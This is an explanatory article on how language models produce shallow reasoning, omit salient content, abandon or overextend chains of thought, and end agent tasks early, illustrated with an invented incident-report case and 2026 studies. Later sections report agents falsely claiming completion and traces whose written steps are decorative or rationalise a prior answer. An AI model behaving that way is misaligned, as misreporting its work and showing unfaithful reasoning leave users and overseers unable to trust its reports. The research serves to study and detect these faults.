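# Shallow reasoning and missing content in language model answers and summaries, and how to detect them

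## What are shallow reasoning, early stopping and missing content?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. People use these models to answer questions, summarise documents and, increasingly, carry out long tasks such as tracing a break-in on a company's network. The results nearly always read well, but the reasoning may be shallow, the work may be unfinished, or something important from the source may be missing. These problems are hard to detect from the finished text alone.

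Shallow reasoning reaches an answer without the steps that would justify it, regardless of how long the reasoning is or whether the answer is right. Early stopping means ending a line of reasoning or a task before the required work is done. (In machine learning, the phrase also has an unrelated meaning, which is halting a model's training before it fits its examples too closely.) An omission is content that a summary or answer needs for its purpose but leaves out.

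Hallucinations and wrong answers are better-known faults. A hallucination is a statement in the output that the source does not support. A wrong answer is one that does not match the facts, and it can follow careful work. For example, a model may set out every step of a long sum and make a mistake in the last addition. One text can have several of these faults, since "wrong" describes an answer, "hallucinated" describes a statement compared with its source, and "shallow" describes how a conclusion was reached. But shallow reasoning, early stopping and omission can each occur in a text with no false statements, so a line-by-line fact-check will not detect them.

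A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), an overview page for a model from the AI developer Anthropic, equates a million tokens with roughly 555,000 words, or about 1.8 tokens per word. That model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, is also a million tokens. Instructions, documents, earlier messages and the model's own output all have to fit inside it. Even when everything fits, accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*.

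Many models write intermediate text, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. Asked for 17 × 24, a model might write 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408, and then give 408 as its answer. An agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. One investigation might take an agent 40 steps, say 25 searches through log files and 15 commands on the affected machines.

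### One incident report, three failures

Suppose an attacker has broken into a company's network, and the security team has written a report with eight facts in it. (The case is invented.)

1. An employee opened a phishing email, a message built to trick its reader, on one laptop.
2. The attacker stole an administrator password.
3. The attacker reached two servers.
4. The attacker used the domain name login-update.example.
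5. Investigators found no sign that customer data left the company.
6. Server logs covering 36 hours are missing.
7. The IT team has changed the stolen password.
8. One server is still unpatched, so it lacks an update that closes a known security hole.

A manager who has to decide whether to close the case asks a model for a summary and gets this:

> An employee opened a phishing email on one laptop. The attacker, who used the domain login-update.example, stole an administrator password and reached two servers. Investigators found no sign that customer data left the company, and the IT team has since changed the password.

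Every statement in it is true to the report, but the manager would probably read it and close the case. It leaves out facts 6 and 8, which are the best reasons for keeping the case open. There is "no sign" that data left, but 36 hours of logs are missing, and nobody can tell what happened in those hours. One server also still has a security hole that the same attacker or another could use.

This summary scores differently on two standard measures. Precision is the share of reported items that are right, here six out of six, or 100%. Recall is the share of required items that are reported. If all eight facts count as required, it is six out of eight, or 75%. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 1 × 0.75 / (1 + 0.75), or about 0.86. The summary gets this respectable score even though it would lead its reader to the wrong decision, because the formula gives the domain name as much weight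 as the missing logs. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that early methods for checking long model-written texts concentrated on precision and neglected recall.

Now the manager gives the full report to another model and asks whether to close the case. The model says to keep it open because the attacker stole an administrator password. The verdict is right, and the theft did happen, but the IT team has already changed that password, so the theft by itself is no longer enough reason to keep the case open. The missing logs and the unpatched server would justify the verdict, but the answer doesn't mention them. A manager who acted on it might order a second password change and think the problem was solved.

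This is shallow reasoning that reaches a correct answer, and a test that marks only the verdict will score it as a success. In *Beyond True or False*, a study of software vulnerability reports, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) count a correct verdict as a failure unless the stated root cause also agrees with an expert-checked one. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) reports that, for memory errors in C and C++ code, the quality of a model's reasoning is decoupled from the correctness of its verdict.

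A model can give the right answer without working through the steps. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes shortcuts in which a model relies on a direct association between the subject of a question and its answer and skips the steps between them. Writing about security often mentions stolen administrator passwords alongside serious incidents, and that association alone could produce the answer "keep it open" whatever the rest of the report contained. The survey also gives an arithmetic example, which is easier to check. Models often treat operations as though order did not matter. This does no harm in 7 + 3 but gives the wrong result in 3 − 7, so a test made up only of additions would never reveal the problem.

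Early stopping can happen during the investigation, before anyone writes the report. The company asks an agent to find out how far the attacker got. The agent examines the laptop, finds the phishing email, correctly writes that it has identified the source of the attack, and ends its run without looking at the password or the servers.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) gives a formal version of this failure under the name premature termination:

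¬ goalMet(output_last, endReq(H))

Here endReq(H) is the task's end conditions, taken from the record H of the run, and goalMet is a judgment on whether the agent's last output satisfies them. If it does not, the agent has stopped too soon. The same work also defines the opposite fault, in which an agent keeps acting after producing its final answer. The result depends on the end conditions, so stopping at the laptop would have been correct if the company had asked only how the attacker first got in.

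Real agents also stop early. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was given a research task with several stages. It wrote down a hypothesis and a way to refute it, reported that the ideas stage was complete, and ended its turn by saying it was ready for the next instruction. The run took four turns and about 65 seconds, and the agent wrote no experiment code. Most agent software lets the model end a run without outside confirmation that the work is finished. In 13 of the 17 frameworks that *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) covers, a run normally ends on a signal from the model itself.

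Early stopping and omission can leave a reader missing the same facts, but a checker has to look for the two problems in different places. The summary above left out two facts that were in its source, so comparing it with the source would reveal the omission. The agent that stopped at the laptop never collected facts 2 to 8, so a summary of its notes could have perfect recall and still leave the manager knowing almost nothing about the attack.

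### How an omission differs from a hallucination

*The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (Van Deemter, 2024) discusses Dušek and Kasner's definitions of hallucination and omission for systems that turn structured data into sentences. A hallucination occurs when the output does not follow from the input, and an omission occurs when the input does not follow from the output. If the data describe a restaurant as Italian and cheap, "an Italian restaurant" omits the price, and "an affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant" hallucinates the vegetarian menu. "A vegetarian restaurant" contains both errors, since it adds the vegetarian menu and leaves out the cuisine and price.

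Hallucination and omission are opposite faults, but in practice a hallucination is much easier to look for, because it is a sentence or number in the output that a checker can compare with the source. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) note in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves no stretch of output to inspect. To find one, the checker has to start from the source and decide whether each item there should have appeared in the output.

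Leaving something out can also mislead a reader. Van Deemter's example is a weather forecast that omits a hurricane. Listeners will infer that no hurricane is coming, and if one hits, the forecast will have misinformed them without containing a false sentence. Similarly, the manager reading the incident summary assumes that its author would have mentioned a 36-hour gap in the evidence.

The logical definition works when a text is supposed to carry over everything in its input, and van Deemter suggests that it may extend to translation. It does not work for summaries, which are meant to leave things out, because it counts anything in the source that does not follow from the summary as an omission.

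### Purpose, salience and coverage

What rescues the idea is purpose. Ehud Reiter, in *Dont ignore omissions!*, a blog post on the evaluation of computer-written text, argues that a checker must first identify the content a text needs in order to do its job, and then see whether that content is present. Reiter adds that carrying over unimportant data may even make a text less useful. So whether the manager's summary omits anything depends on who is reading it and why. One reasonable allocation of the eight facts looks like this:

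| What the reader has to do | Facts required | Absent from the summary | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to close the case | 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8 | 60% |
| Block the attacker's domain | 4 | none | 100% |
| Tell customers whether their data is safe | 5, 6 | 6 | 50% |

The text is identical in all three rows. Someone else might fill in the middle column differently, for instance by adding fact 2 to the first row, and the recall figures would then change.

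Finding an omission therefore requires judging both salience, which is how much a piece of source content matters for the summary's purpose, and coverage, which is whether, or how far, the summary includes it. Fact 6 is an omission because it is salient for the manager but not covered. Fact 4 is covered but hardly salient. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) builds a detector for hospital summaries on this distinction. It defines the salience of a sentence in a patient's notes as the probability that a clinician would include its content in the summary. Coverage can be absent, indirectly reflected or directly stated. If the manager's summary had mentioned "some missing logs" without the 36 hours, fact 6 would have counted as indirectly reflected.

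People disagree about coverage too, even though checking it seems mechanical. Lin and colleagues had two internal medicine clinicians independently label 300 sentences from patients' notes on that three-level scale, against summaries that other clinicians had written. Their agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.647, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

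Salience is harder still, because the checker has no list of what should be included. Dejl and colleagues consider it practically impossible to specify exactly which facts a response must contain. They therefore choose a set of reference texts, assume that it contains all the key information, and measure what share of its relevant facts the response covers. Lin and colleagues instead learn salience from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used. With either method, the reliability of a recall figure depends on the choice of reference texts or summaries.

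### Who does the checking, and how well

Checking by hand is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that evaluates another model's output. Lu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether each stated root cause matched the reference. They compared 400 of its verdicts with an expert consensus. The judge was wrong in 1.5% of the matches and 9% of the mismatches, so it rejected sound explanations more often than it accepted bad ones.

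Many detectors give a score instead of a yes or no. The usual measure of their accuracy is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. For example, ten faulty and ten sound summaries make 100 pairs, and if the faulty summary scores higher in 80 of them, the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Karkehabadi and colleagues tested their method on 80 pairs of summaries with and without a chosen fact. Its AUROC was between 0.764 and 0.825, depending on which model did the scoring, compared with 0.640 for the best other method they tried.

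The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that a detector flags as faulty. Even when this rate is low, many of the flags can be false if faulty outputs are rare. Suppose a detector checks 200 sound summaries and ten faulty ones. If it flags all ten faulty summaries and ten of the sound ones, its false alarm rate is 5%, but half of its 20 flags are false.

### Where research attention has gone

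Reiter ran a quick search of the papers from two large language technology conferences. For the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), "hallucination" returned 96 papers and "omission" returned none. For EMNLP 2025, a conference on empirical methods in the same field, the counts were 64 and 1. The imbalance was smaller in a copy of the ACL's paper archive from early 2024, which had about five papers on hallucination for each one on omission.

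A keyword count can miss work that calls the same problem incompleteness, coverage or recall, and Dejl and colleagues use "comprehensiveness" in their title. The search of the older archive may also have worked differently from the two newer ones, so the apparent change in the ratio from five to one to 160 to one is somewhat doubtful. It is harder to attribute the greater number of papers on hallucinations than on omissions to these flaws. Reiter's explanation is that researchers prefer problems they already know how to handle, and hallucinations are easier to find. Papers focused on omissions have appeared since those two conferences, including *OmitEHR* and *COVERAGE-TRACE*, both in November 2026.

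The attention that omissions and hallucinations get also doesn't match how often each occurs, at least in medicine. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations.

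## Why can a long chain of thought still be shallow?

In the invented incident above, the model that said to keep the case open gave one inadequate reason. Having a model reason at length before it answers often helps, but it can also fill thousands of tokens by starting one idea after another and finishing none of them, or by continuing to write after it has settled on an answer.

### Good ideas left unfinished

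Underthinking means leaving a promising line of reasoning before working it out. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* for models like OpenAI's o1, which write a long chain of thought before answering. In one example, the open model QwQ-32B-Preview was given a problem about two equations that describe ellipses. It began with the sound idea of setting the two expressions equal, but dropped it after 411 tokens, went through 24 other ideas, and ended with a guess after 7,681 tokens.

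To count such cases, the researchers split each trace (the chain of thought a model wrote for one question) into separate ideas, or thoughts. They read QwQ's traces and collected expressions that mark a change of approach, such as "alternatively". Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, then found these expressions in every trace and judged whether the approach had really changed at each one. Two further models received each thought with the problem and the right answer, and rated how confident they were that the thought could lead to that answer if followed through. A thought counted as correct if at least one of them gave it the top rating, 2 out of 2.

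On average, wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched between thoughts 418% more often. Difficulty may explain part of this, because harder problems lead to more switches and more mistakes. A model with no idea how to solve a problem will also switch often. Wang and colleagues therefore checked the wrong answers for correct thoughts, and found at least one in more than 70% of them.

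That share may be too high. In a check on 90 thoughts already known to be right or wrong, the method accepted about 18% of the wrong ones. If such errors were independent, the method would have about an 87% chance of accepting at least one thought in a trace of ten wrong ones (1 − 0.818¹⁰ ≈ 0.87). Errors within one trace are probably related, so the actual chance is lower, but still large enough to matter.

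The underthinking score measures how much of a wrong answer came after its first correct thought:

ξ_UT = (1/N) × Σ (1 − T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ)

Here N is the number of wrong answers, Tᵢ is the number of tokens in the i-th one, and T̂ᵢ is the number up to the end of its first correct thought. Suppose a wrong answer is 8,000 tokens long and its first correct thought ends at token 2,000. It scores 1 − 2,000/8,000 = 0.75, meaning that three quarters of its tokens came after that thought. A wrong answer with no correct thought scores 0, because the model had no correct thought to abandon. If these were the only two wrong answers on a test, the model's score would be their average, 0.375.

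The score is averaged over wrong answers only, so a more accurate model can have a worse (higher) score. On the hardest problems in MATH-500, a set of school competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 got 92.5% right and scored 0.654, while QwQ got 84.3% right and scored 0.582. On the 2024 AIME, a harder American competition, the order of the scores was reversed, with R1 at 0.370 and QwQ at 0.650.

### Discouraging the switch

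If switching too early causes wrong answers, a model that switches less should get more answers right. Wang and colleagues tested this by adjusting the scores from which a model picks its next token:

ẑ = z − α, for a switching word within β tokens of the start of a thought
ẑ = z, otherwise

Here z is the original score, and the paper sets α = 3 and β = 600. Subtracting 3 divides the odds of a word such as "alternatively" by about 20. After 600 tokens the penalty ends, and the model can switch approaches freely.

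QwQ's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%, even though its switching words fell from 13.8 per answer to 5.7. Probably either most of R1's switches did little harm or the model changed course in other ways. When the prompt told R1 to complete every idea, its accuracy fell to 72.4%.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *SmartSwitch* that a blanket penalty also discourages a model from leaving bad ideas. Their method looks for the same kind of cue word, then uses a separate model, trained to rate steps of reasoning, to score the thought before it. If the score is above 0.7, the software goes back to the end of that thought and inserts a prompt saying that the idea looks promising and deserves more work. Otherwise the model continues with its new idea.

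With SmartSwitch, QwQ-32B rose from 63.3% to 73.3% on AIME 2025, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output rose from 30.0% to 53.3%. Gains on MATH-500 were 2 points or less. Each AIME test has 30 questions, so QwQ-32B's ten-point gain equals only three questions. Zhang and colleagues describe all their scores as averages over 32 responses, but all ten SmartSwitch scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME tests correspond to a whole number of questions, which would rarely happen with such averages. The gains were probably measured over fewer runs.

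In October 2026, Peng, Yang and colleagues retested the switching penalty on four open models in *SteadyThought*, and it looked weaker. They also added a training method of their own. At each switch, they forced the model to continue its current thought. Where this led to the right answer, they trained the model to prefer that continuation to what it had originally written. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over three mathematics tests and one programming test. Its "no thinking" column relates to a different problem, discussed below.

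| Model | Unchanged | Switching penalty | Steady Thought training | No thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 55.43 | 55.93 | 57.28 | 37.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.23 | 81.98 | 84.23 | 62.55 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 79.73 | 80.93 | 82.03 | 50.75 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.85 | 84.90 | 87.78 | 77.45 |

The penalty added between 0.05 and 1.75 points, but on AIME 2024 it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by almost 4. The training did better than the penalty and also shortened the output by 19% to 35%. After training, the models recovered more often when Peng and colleagues started them off with a wrong first thought. The 1.5B model recovered in 20.3% of cases, up from 13.2%, and Qwen3-8B in 26.6%, up from 23.5%.

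These four models all date from 2025. Outside researchers cannot count switches in the leading commercial models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish raw chains of thought, according to the 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*.

### Too little reasoning, and too much

Some authors also use "underthinking" for very short or absent reasoning. This is different from abandoning a good idea, since a model that skips its reasoning has no idea to abandon. Peng and colleagues deliberately caused this by closing the model's thinking section before the model had written anything, and average accuracy fell by 7 to 29 points.

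The drop in accuracy depended heavily on difficulty. Qwen3-8B fell from 95.6% to 93.6% on grade-school word problems, but from 62.1% to 25.8% on AIME. Qwen3-32B lost only 2.5 points on AIME, but it wrote 9,772 tokens per question, compared with 10,087 before. It had apparently moved its reasoning into the answer, so an empty thinking section doesn't prove that a model skipped the reasoning.

Overthinking is the opposite problem, in which a model keeps reasoning past the point where it helps and may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They collected 92,448 traces from six open models and cut each one at many points. At every cut, they had the model answer 16 times from the reasoning so far, then took the earliest point with the highest accuracy as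 the best place to stop. For example, if an 8,000-token trace first reaches its highest accuracy at token 3,000, with 14 of 16 answers right, and ends with 12 right, then 62.5% of the tokens came after the best point and accuracy fell by 12.5 percentage points.

Across all six models, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after the best point, and accuracy fell by 9.03 points from there to the end. Some of that fall is an artefact of choosing the best point in hindsight, because picking the highest of many noisy readings will show a decline afterwards even where the true accuracy is flat. A larger share of tokens after the best point did not always mean a larger drop in accuracy. On MATH-500, 78.8% of the tokens came after the best point but accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, while on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, 61.4% came after it and accuracy fell by 17 points.

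One reasoning trace can show both underthinking and overthinking. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer after 8,000 tokens, and its first correct thought ended at token 2,000. This is underthinking because the model abandoned a workable idea. If it would have answered correctly when stopped at token 2,000, the remaining 6,000 tokens are also overthinking. In that case, either penalizing switches between ideas or stopping the model early might have produced the right answer. But if the idea was sound but incomplete at token 2,000, the model would have had to guess if stopped there.

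Guan and colleagues calculate that stopping each trace at the best point, chosen with perfect hindsight, would match the accuracy of full reasoning with 14.2% of the tokens. It could also raise accuracy from about 72% to 81%. With the same hindsight, choosing one token limit per question would need 35.0% of the tokens to match full reasoning, and choosing only between full reasoning and none would need 71.4%. They also tested one published method of each kind, and all three fell short of the hindsight results.

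Cruder methods can greatly reduce accuracy. Peng and colleagues tested one that makes words such as "wait" almost impossible for a model to write. It cut the 14B model's output by a quarter and lowered the model's AIME score from 60.4% to 49.2%. But on Qwen3-8B, the same method cut token use by 22% and slightly raised average accuracy.

A fixed limit on reasoning length is also hard to set. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) covers theory of mind, which is reasoning about what other people believe or want. Qwen3-8B scored better with a limit of 1,500 tokens than with unlimited reasoning or no reasoning. But the 32B model did best with 2,000 tokens on one test and 1,000 on another, so a limit tuned on one kind of question may be wrong for another.

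### Measuring depth without counting tokens

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) looks for depth inside the network. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can read a provisional prediction of the next token after each one. Predictions of routine words such as "and" tend to settle in early layers, while the predicted number after an equals sign may keep changing until close to the final layer.

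A token counts as "deep-thinking" if its prediction first comes close to the final one in roughly the last 15% of layers, which means layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model. Two predictions are close if their Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is 0.5 or less. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of deep-thinking tokens in an answer, so an 8,000-token answer with 1,200 of them has a ratio of 0.15.

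Over eight model variants and four tests, the ratio's average correlation with accuracy was 0.687. For the number of tokens it was −0.594, so longer answers were more often wrong. But Chen and colleagues sorted the answers into five groups and correlated the group averages, so each correlation is based on only five points and ignores the variation among individual answers. The ratio's results also varied widely, with a correlation of −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on AIME 2024. A measure of the model's confidence in its own wording averaged 0.605 without using intermediate layers. Even a perfect correlation with accuracy wouldn't show that the written steps justify the answer, because a model can revise its predictions until the last layer and still write steps that don't.

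Depth can also be a property of the problem. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) defines it as the smallest number of operations needed to solve a puzzle, such as moves that rearrange a row of items into a given order. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and under 10% beyond depth 50. Once the model makes a mistake, its later steps start from the wrong arrangement, however careful they look.

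In their model of this decline, the chance of an error grows with every step, because the text so far makes the current state harder to retrieve. The chance of getting m steps right is then at most

exp(−m·ε₀ − γ·m(m + 1) / 2L)

where ε₀ is the error rate at the start and γ/L is how much it grows per step. With their values for GPT-4o, 2% at the start and 0.1 percentage points more at each step, the formula gives 77% for 10 steps and 34% for 30. They fitted those values to the accuracy curve, so the close match is no independent test of the explanation.

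Prompting models to reason longer added only 0.8 points. Letting them delegate the work to tools helped far more. Across twelve models, accuracy on the puzzles was 76% to 94% with tools and 17% to 42% with written reasoning alone. Guo and colleagues limit the claim to tasks that require an exact state at every step. They expect longer reasoning to keep helping with ordinary word problems, which need few steps.

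### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

Anyone who judges depth by reading a trace assumes that the trace shows how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by measuring how early DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B settled on their answers to multiple-choice questions. At each stage of a trace, a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity) predicted the final answer. The researchers also interrupted the model and made it answer immediately. For comparison, a second language model read the text so far and identified which answer, if any, the text had reached.

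On MMLU, a broad test that mostly calls for recall, the probe and the forced choice could often give the final answer near the start, well before the reader could find it in the text. On GPQA Diamond, the three methods improved at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues report the average gap between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement. For R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The two tests differed much less for GPT-OSS, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227.

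On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe put more than 90% on one option before R1 had written a word. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe started at 90% or more and stayed there. The other traces had about twice as many moments per step when the model backtracked, reconsidered or suddenly realised something, so those moments do seem to go with real uncertainty.

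An early answer to a recall question isn't necessarily a fault, because there may be little to work out. It can also save money. Stopping R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of its MMLU accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA a threshold of 80% kept the same share of accuracy and saved half. (The paper's abstract gives different savings, up to 80% and 30%.)

Other researchers have looked at individual steps. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly change the numbers in one step and see how far the model's confidence in its original answer moves. In the sum 17 × 24, they might change "17 × 4 = 68" to "17 × 4 = 70" and check whether the model still answers 408. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too, which shows whether the step can support the answer without them. The score is the average size of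 the two effects:

TTS = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

If confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.93 in the first case and from 0.50 to 0.40 in the second, the step scores ½ (0.02 + 0.10) = 0.06. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. In tests of two 2026 models on the MATH problem set, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were over 30% of the steps from Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model. In some of these steps, the model appeared to check its own work. In one example the check was correct, but after the earlier numbers had changed, the model did not use it and gave a wrong answer.

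The decorative steps seem to be dispensable. When the lowest-scoring half of the steps was removed from the traces of another model, Nemotron3-Super-120B, it kept most of its accuracy, but removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. Zhao and colleagues describe the score as an approximate probe, designed mainly for mathematics, that may miss some of the ways a step can matter.

A chain of thought can also justify an answer that the model was already likely to give. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, wrote 7,400 pairs of questions, such as "Does Lota, Chile have larger area than Buffalo, New York?" and the same question with the cities swapped. The correct answer is yes for exactly one question in each pair. Each model answered every question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on its two questions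 differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question.

By this standard, 19.6% of pairs were unfaithful for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 16.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking and 5.3% for DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 3.2%, when it could think for up to 1,024 tokens. Raising the limit to 64,000 tokens increased the rate. With the lower limit, the model often declined to answer for lack of information, but with the higher limit it sometimes invented reasons for a yes or a no.

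Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalisation is the more likely explanation, partly because they could detect some of the bias inside the models before any reasoning began. They accept that they have not settled the direction of cause. The wording of a question may instead change which facts a model recalls, and the model may then base its answer on those facts. All the models in this experiment are now old, so the rates are poor estimates for current ones.

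Researchers still disagree about what traces are. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment from the lab of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, in which replacing correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones did not hurt a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati compares a trace to mumbling to jog one's memory. The words may help produce an answer without describing how it was produced.

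Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the company's model reasons as a human would. He cites the chain of thought behind its May 2026 solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of that chain, which two human experts produced with another of its models. Bubeck also rejects an earlier critique of AI reasoning by Apple researchers, blaming its results on a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

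Both sides accept that the models solve hard problems. A mathematician can check a finished proof without trusting the trace behind it, but an answer such as "keep the case open" contains no proof, so its reader depends more on a trustworthy trace. Bubeck's point about obsolete models applies less to the work on decorative steps, which includes models from 2026. But those are open models, and the test requires editing the raw trace, so outside researchers cannot find out how many steps in the leading commercial models' traces are decorative.

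## Why do agents stop while work is still open?

Early stopping is easier to measure than shallow reasoning because an agent leaves behind files, commands and altered records as well as its written reasoning. Researchers can compare these with what the task required. Several groups did so in 2026 and found that agents often end their own runs with time left and work unfinished.

### How often agents stop early

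Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, studied 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of 36 research-engineering tasks such as tuning code for graphics chips. Seven models had 2 to 12 hours per task, and a program scored nearly every version of the work they saved. In 65.6% of runs, the agent ended the run itself, at a median of 32% of its time budget. GPT-5.5 ended 97% of its runs itself, while GLM-5.2 ended 38%.

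The researchers compared runs by the same model on the same task at the same moment. Agents were more likely to stop just after submitting work. After controlling for this, neither the current score nor the time since the last improvement predicted a stop. The final submission before a stop set a new best score only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for other submissions in the same runs. When one run stopped and another with a similar score kept working, the second gained an average of 4.8 more points out of 100 by the deadline.

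Zheng and colleagues also analysed a second benchmark, FrontierSWE, which includes newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6. On this benchmark, 77.4% of runs ended before the 20-hour limit. The benchmark doesn't record why, but in nearly all of those runs the agent had submitted work shortly before the end.

An AutoLab task has no natural end, since code can nearly always run a little faster. An agent that stops at 32% of its budget has given up possible points, but it may not have left any required work undone. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) measures unfinished required work more directly, using 47 simulations built from real cases in which an advocate helps a patient get care. In one case, a patient needs a new walker, so the agent must find out which insurance plan pays, get a prescription and place an order with a supplier. Every case has a list of required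 outcomes, and the agent may take up to 150 actions.

Fourteen models made 1,974 runs, of which 1,053 missed at least one required outcome. In 744 of these incomplete runs (71%), the agent used its "finish" tool while required work was still open. Only 219 ran out of actions. The agent had performed at least one operation in 97% of the runs it finished early.

Early stopping seems to get worse as tasks grow. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) gave five models 1,050 business tasks and measured each task's size by the amount of text that a working solution exchanges with its tools. On the smallest tasks, 2.4% of the failed final answers came from agents that had met less than a quarter of their goals and still had over half of their tool calls left. On the largest tasks, about 16 times as big, the share was 54.0%.

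### When the agent reports success

An early stop does less harm if the agent reports what is still open, because somebody else can then take over. Vasudevan and colleagues had reviewers read the final summaries without seeing the results. Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) were false. Claude Opus 5 was right in 88% of such claims and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 30%. A third of all summaries instead reported a mixture of finished and open work, so many early stops came without a clear false claim. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48), so these percentages are approximate.

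How often agents falsely report success also depends heavily on the setting. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured the share of failed runs that ended with such a report. It was 45% to 48% in customer-service tasks where only the agent could change the records, but 3% in telecom tasks where the simulated customer could act too, perhaps because customers say so when their phone still doesn't work. It was 75.8% among coding agents that explicitly stated whether they had finished.

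Reports made during the work are also unreliable, although many of their errors understate progress. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, agents solving a customer's phone problems had to end each message with a tag naming the stage they had reached. The researchers worked out the correct tag from the state of the simulation. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before they acted and after they had finished, but less than 12% of the time in between. Most of their wrong tags named a stage they had already passed. GPT-6 Astra got every mid-task tag right once the researchers had removed some stray formatting, but it tagged only 48.1% of finished tasks as finished.

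Agents still declare tasks done too early, and this has immediate effects if the software acts on the claim. In one run, the task required a connection speed of at least 200 megabits per second. The agent measured 27.5 and declared the task done, and the software ended the run.

### Explanations for the early stop

The AutoLab results suggest that agents treat submitting work as the end of the job. Of the runs that agents ended themselves, 86.7% ended with the agent claiming the work was complete, while only 3.4% of the closing messages mentioned time. Agents checked the clock in about a tenth of all runs. In an ordinary chat, a model ends its turn when it delivers its answer, and agents may have carried this habit over to tasks where they could submit many times.

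About 11% of the stops were accidents. The agent announced its next step and then ended its turn, wrote a tool command as ordinary text that the software did not execute, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there. The research agent described earlier made this last mistake when it ended its run waiting for the next instruction. Every agent in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* was supposed to carry its project from idea to final report without human help.

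An agent may also stop because it can't find a way to do what remains. Vasudevan and colleagues tested this by giving two models a route that was known to work. The share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2, so the models could evidently carry out the steps. But an agent with a complete route can also see which steps are still open, so the experiment can't show whether agents without the route saw the remaining work and got stuck or never noticed it.

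Low reasoning effort is a third possible cause. When the same researchers lowered Muse Spark's reasoning setting, its share of fully correct runs fell by 27 percentage points. The share that reached all the required outcomes, whether or not the agent broke a rule on the way, fell by only 8.5 points. Less reasoning therefore led this model to break more rules, but had a smaller effect on whether it finished.

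None of these causes explains why agents also make the opposite mistake and continue when they should stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) covers coding tasks with an obstacle that the agent cannot remove without outside help. Agents collected enough evidence of the obstacle in 98.6% of runs, yet in 33.5% they continued until their budget ran out. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a human cut the share of runs that used up their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents with a search tool that had stopped working. The agents called its results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most rarely stopped using it for that reason. Agents' decisions to stop seem to depend only loosely on what they have learned, which can make them stop too early or too late.

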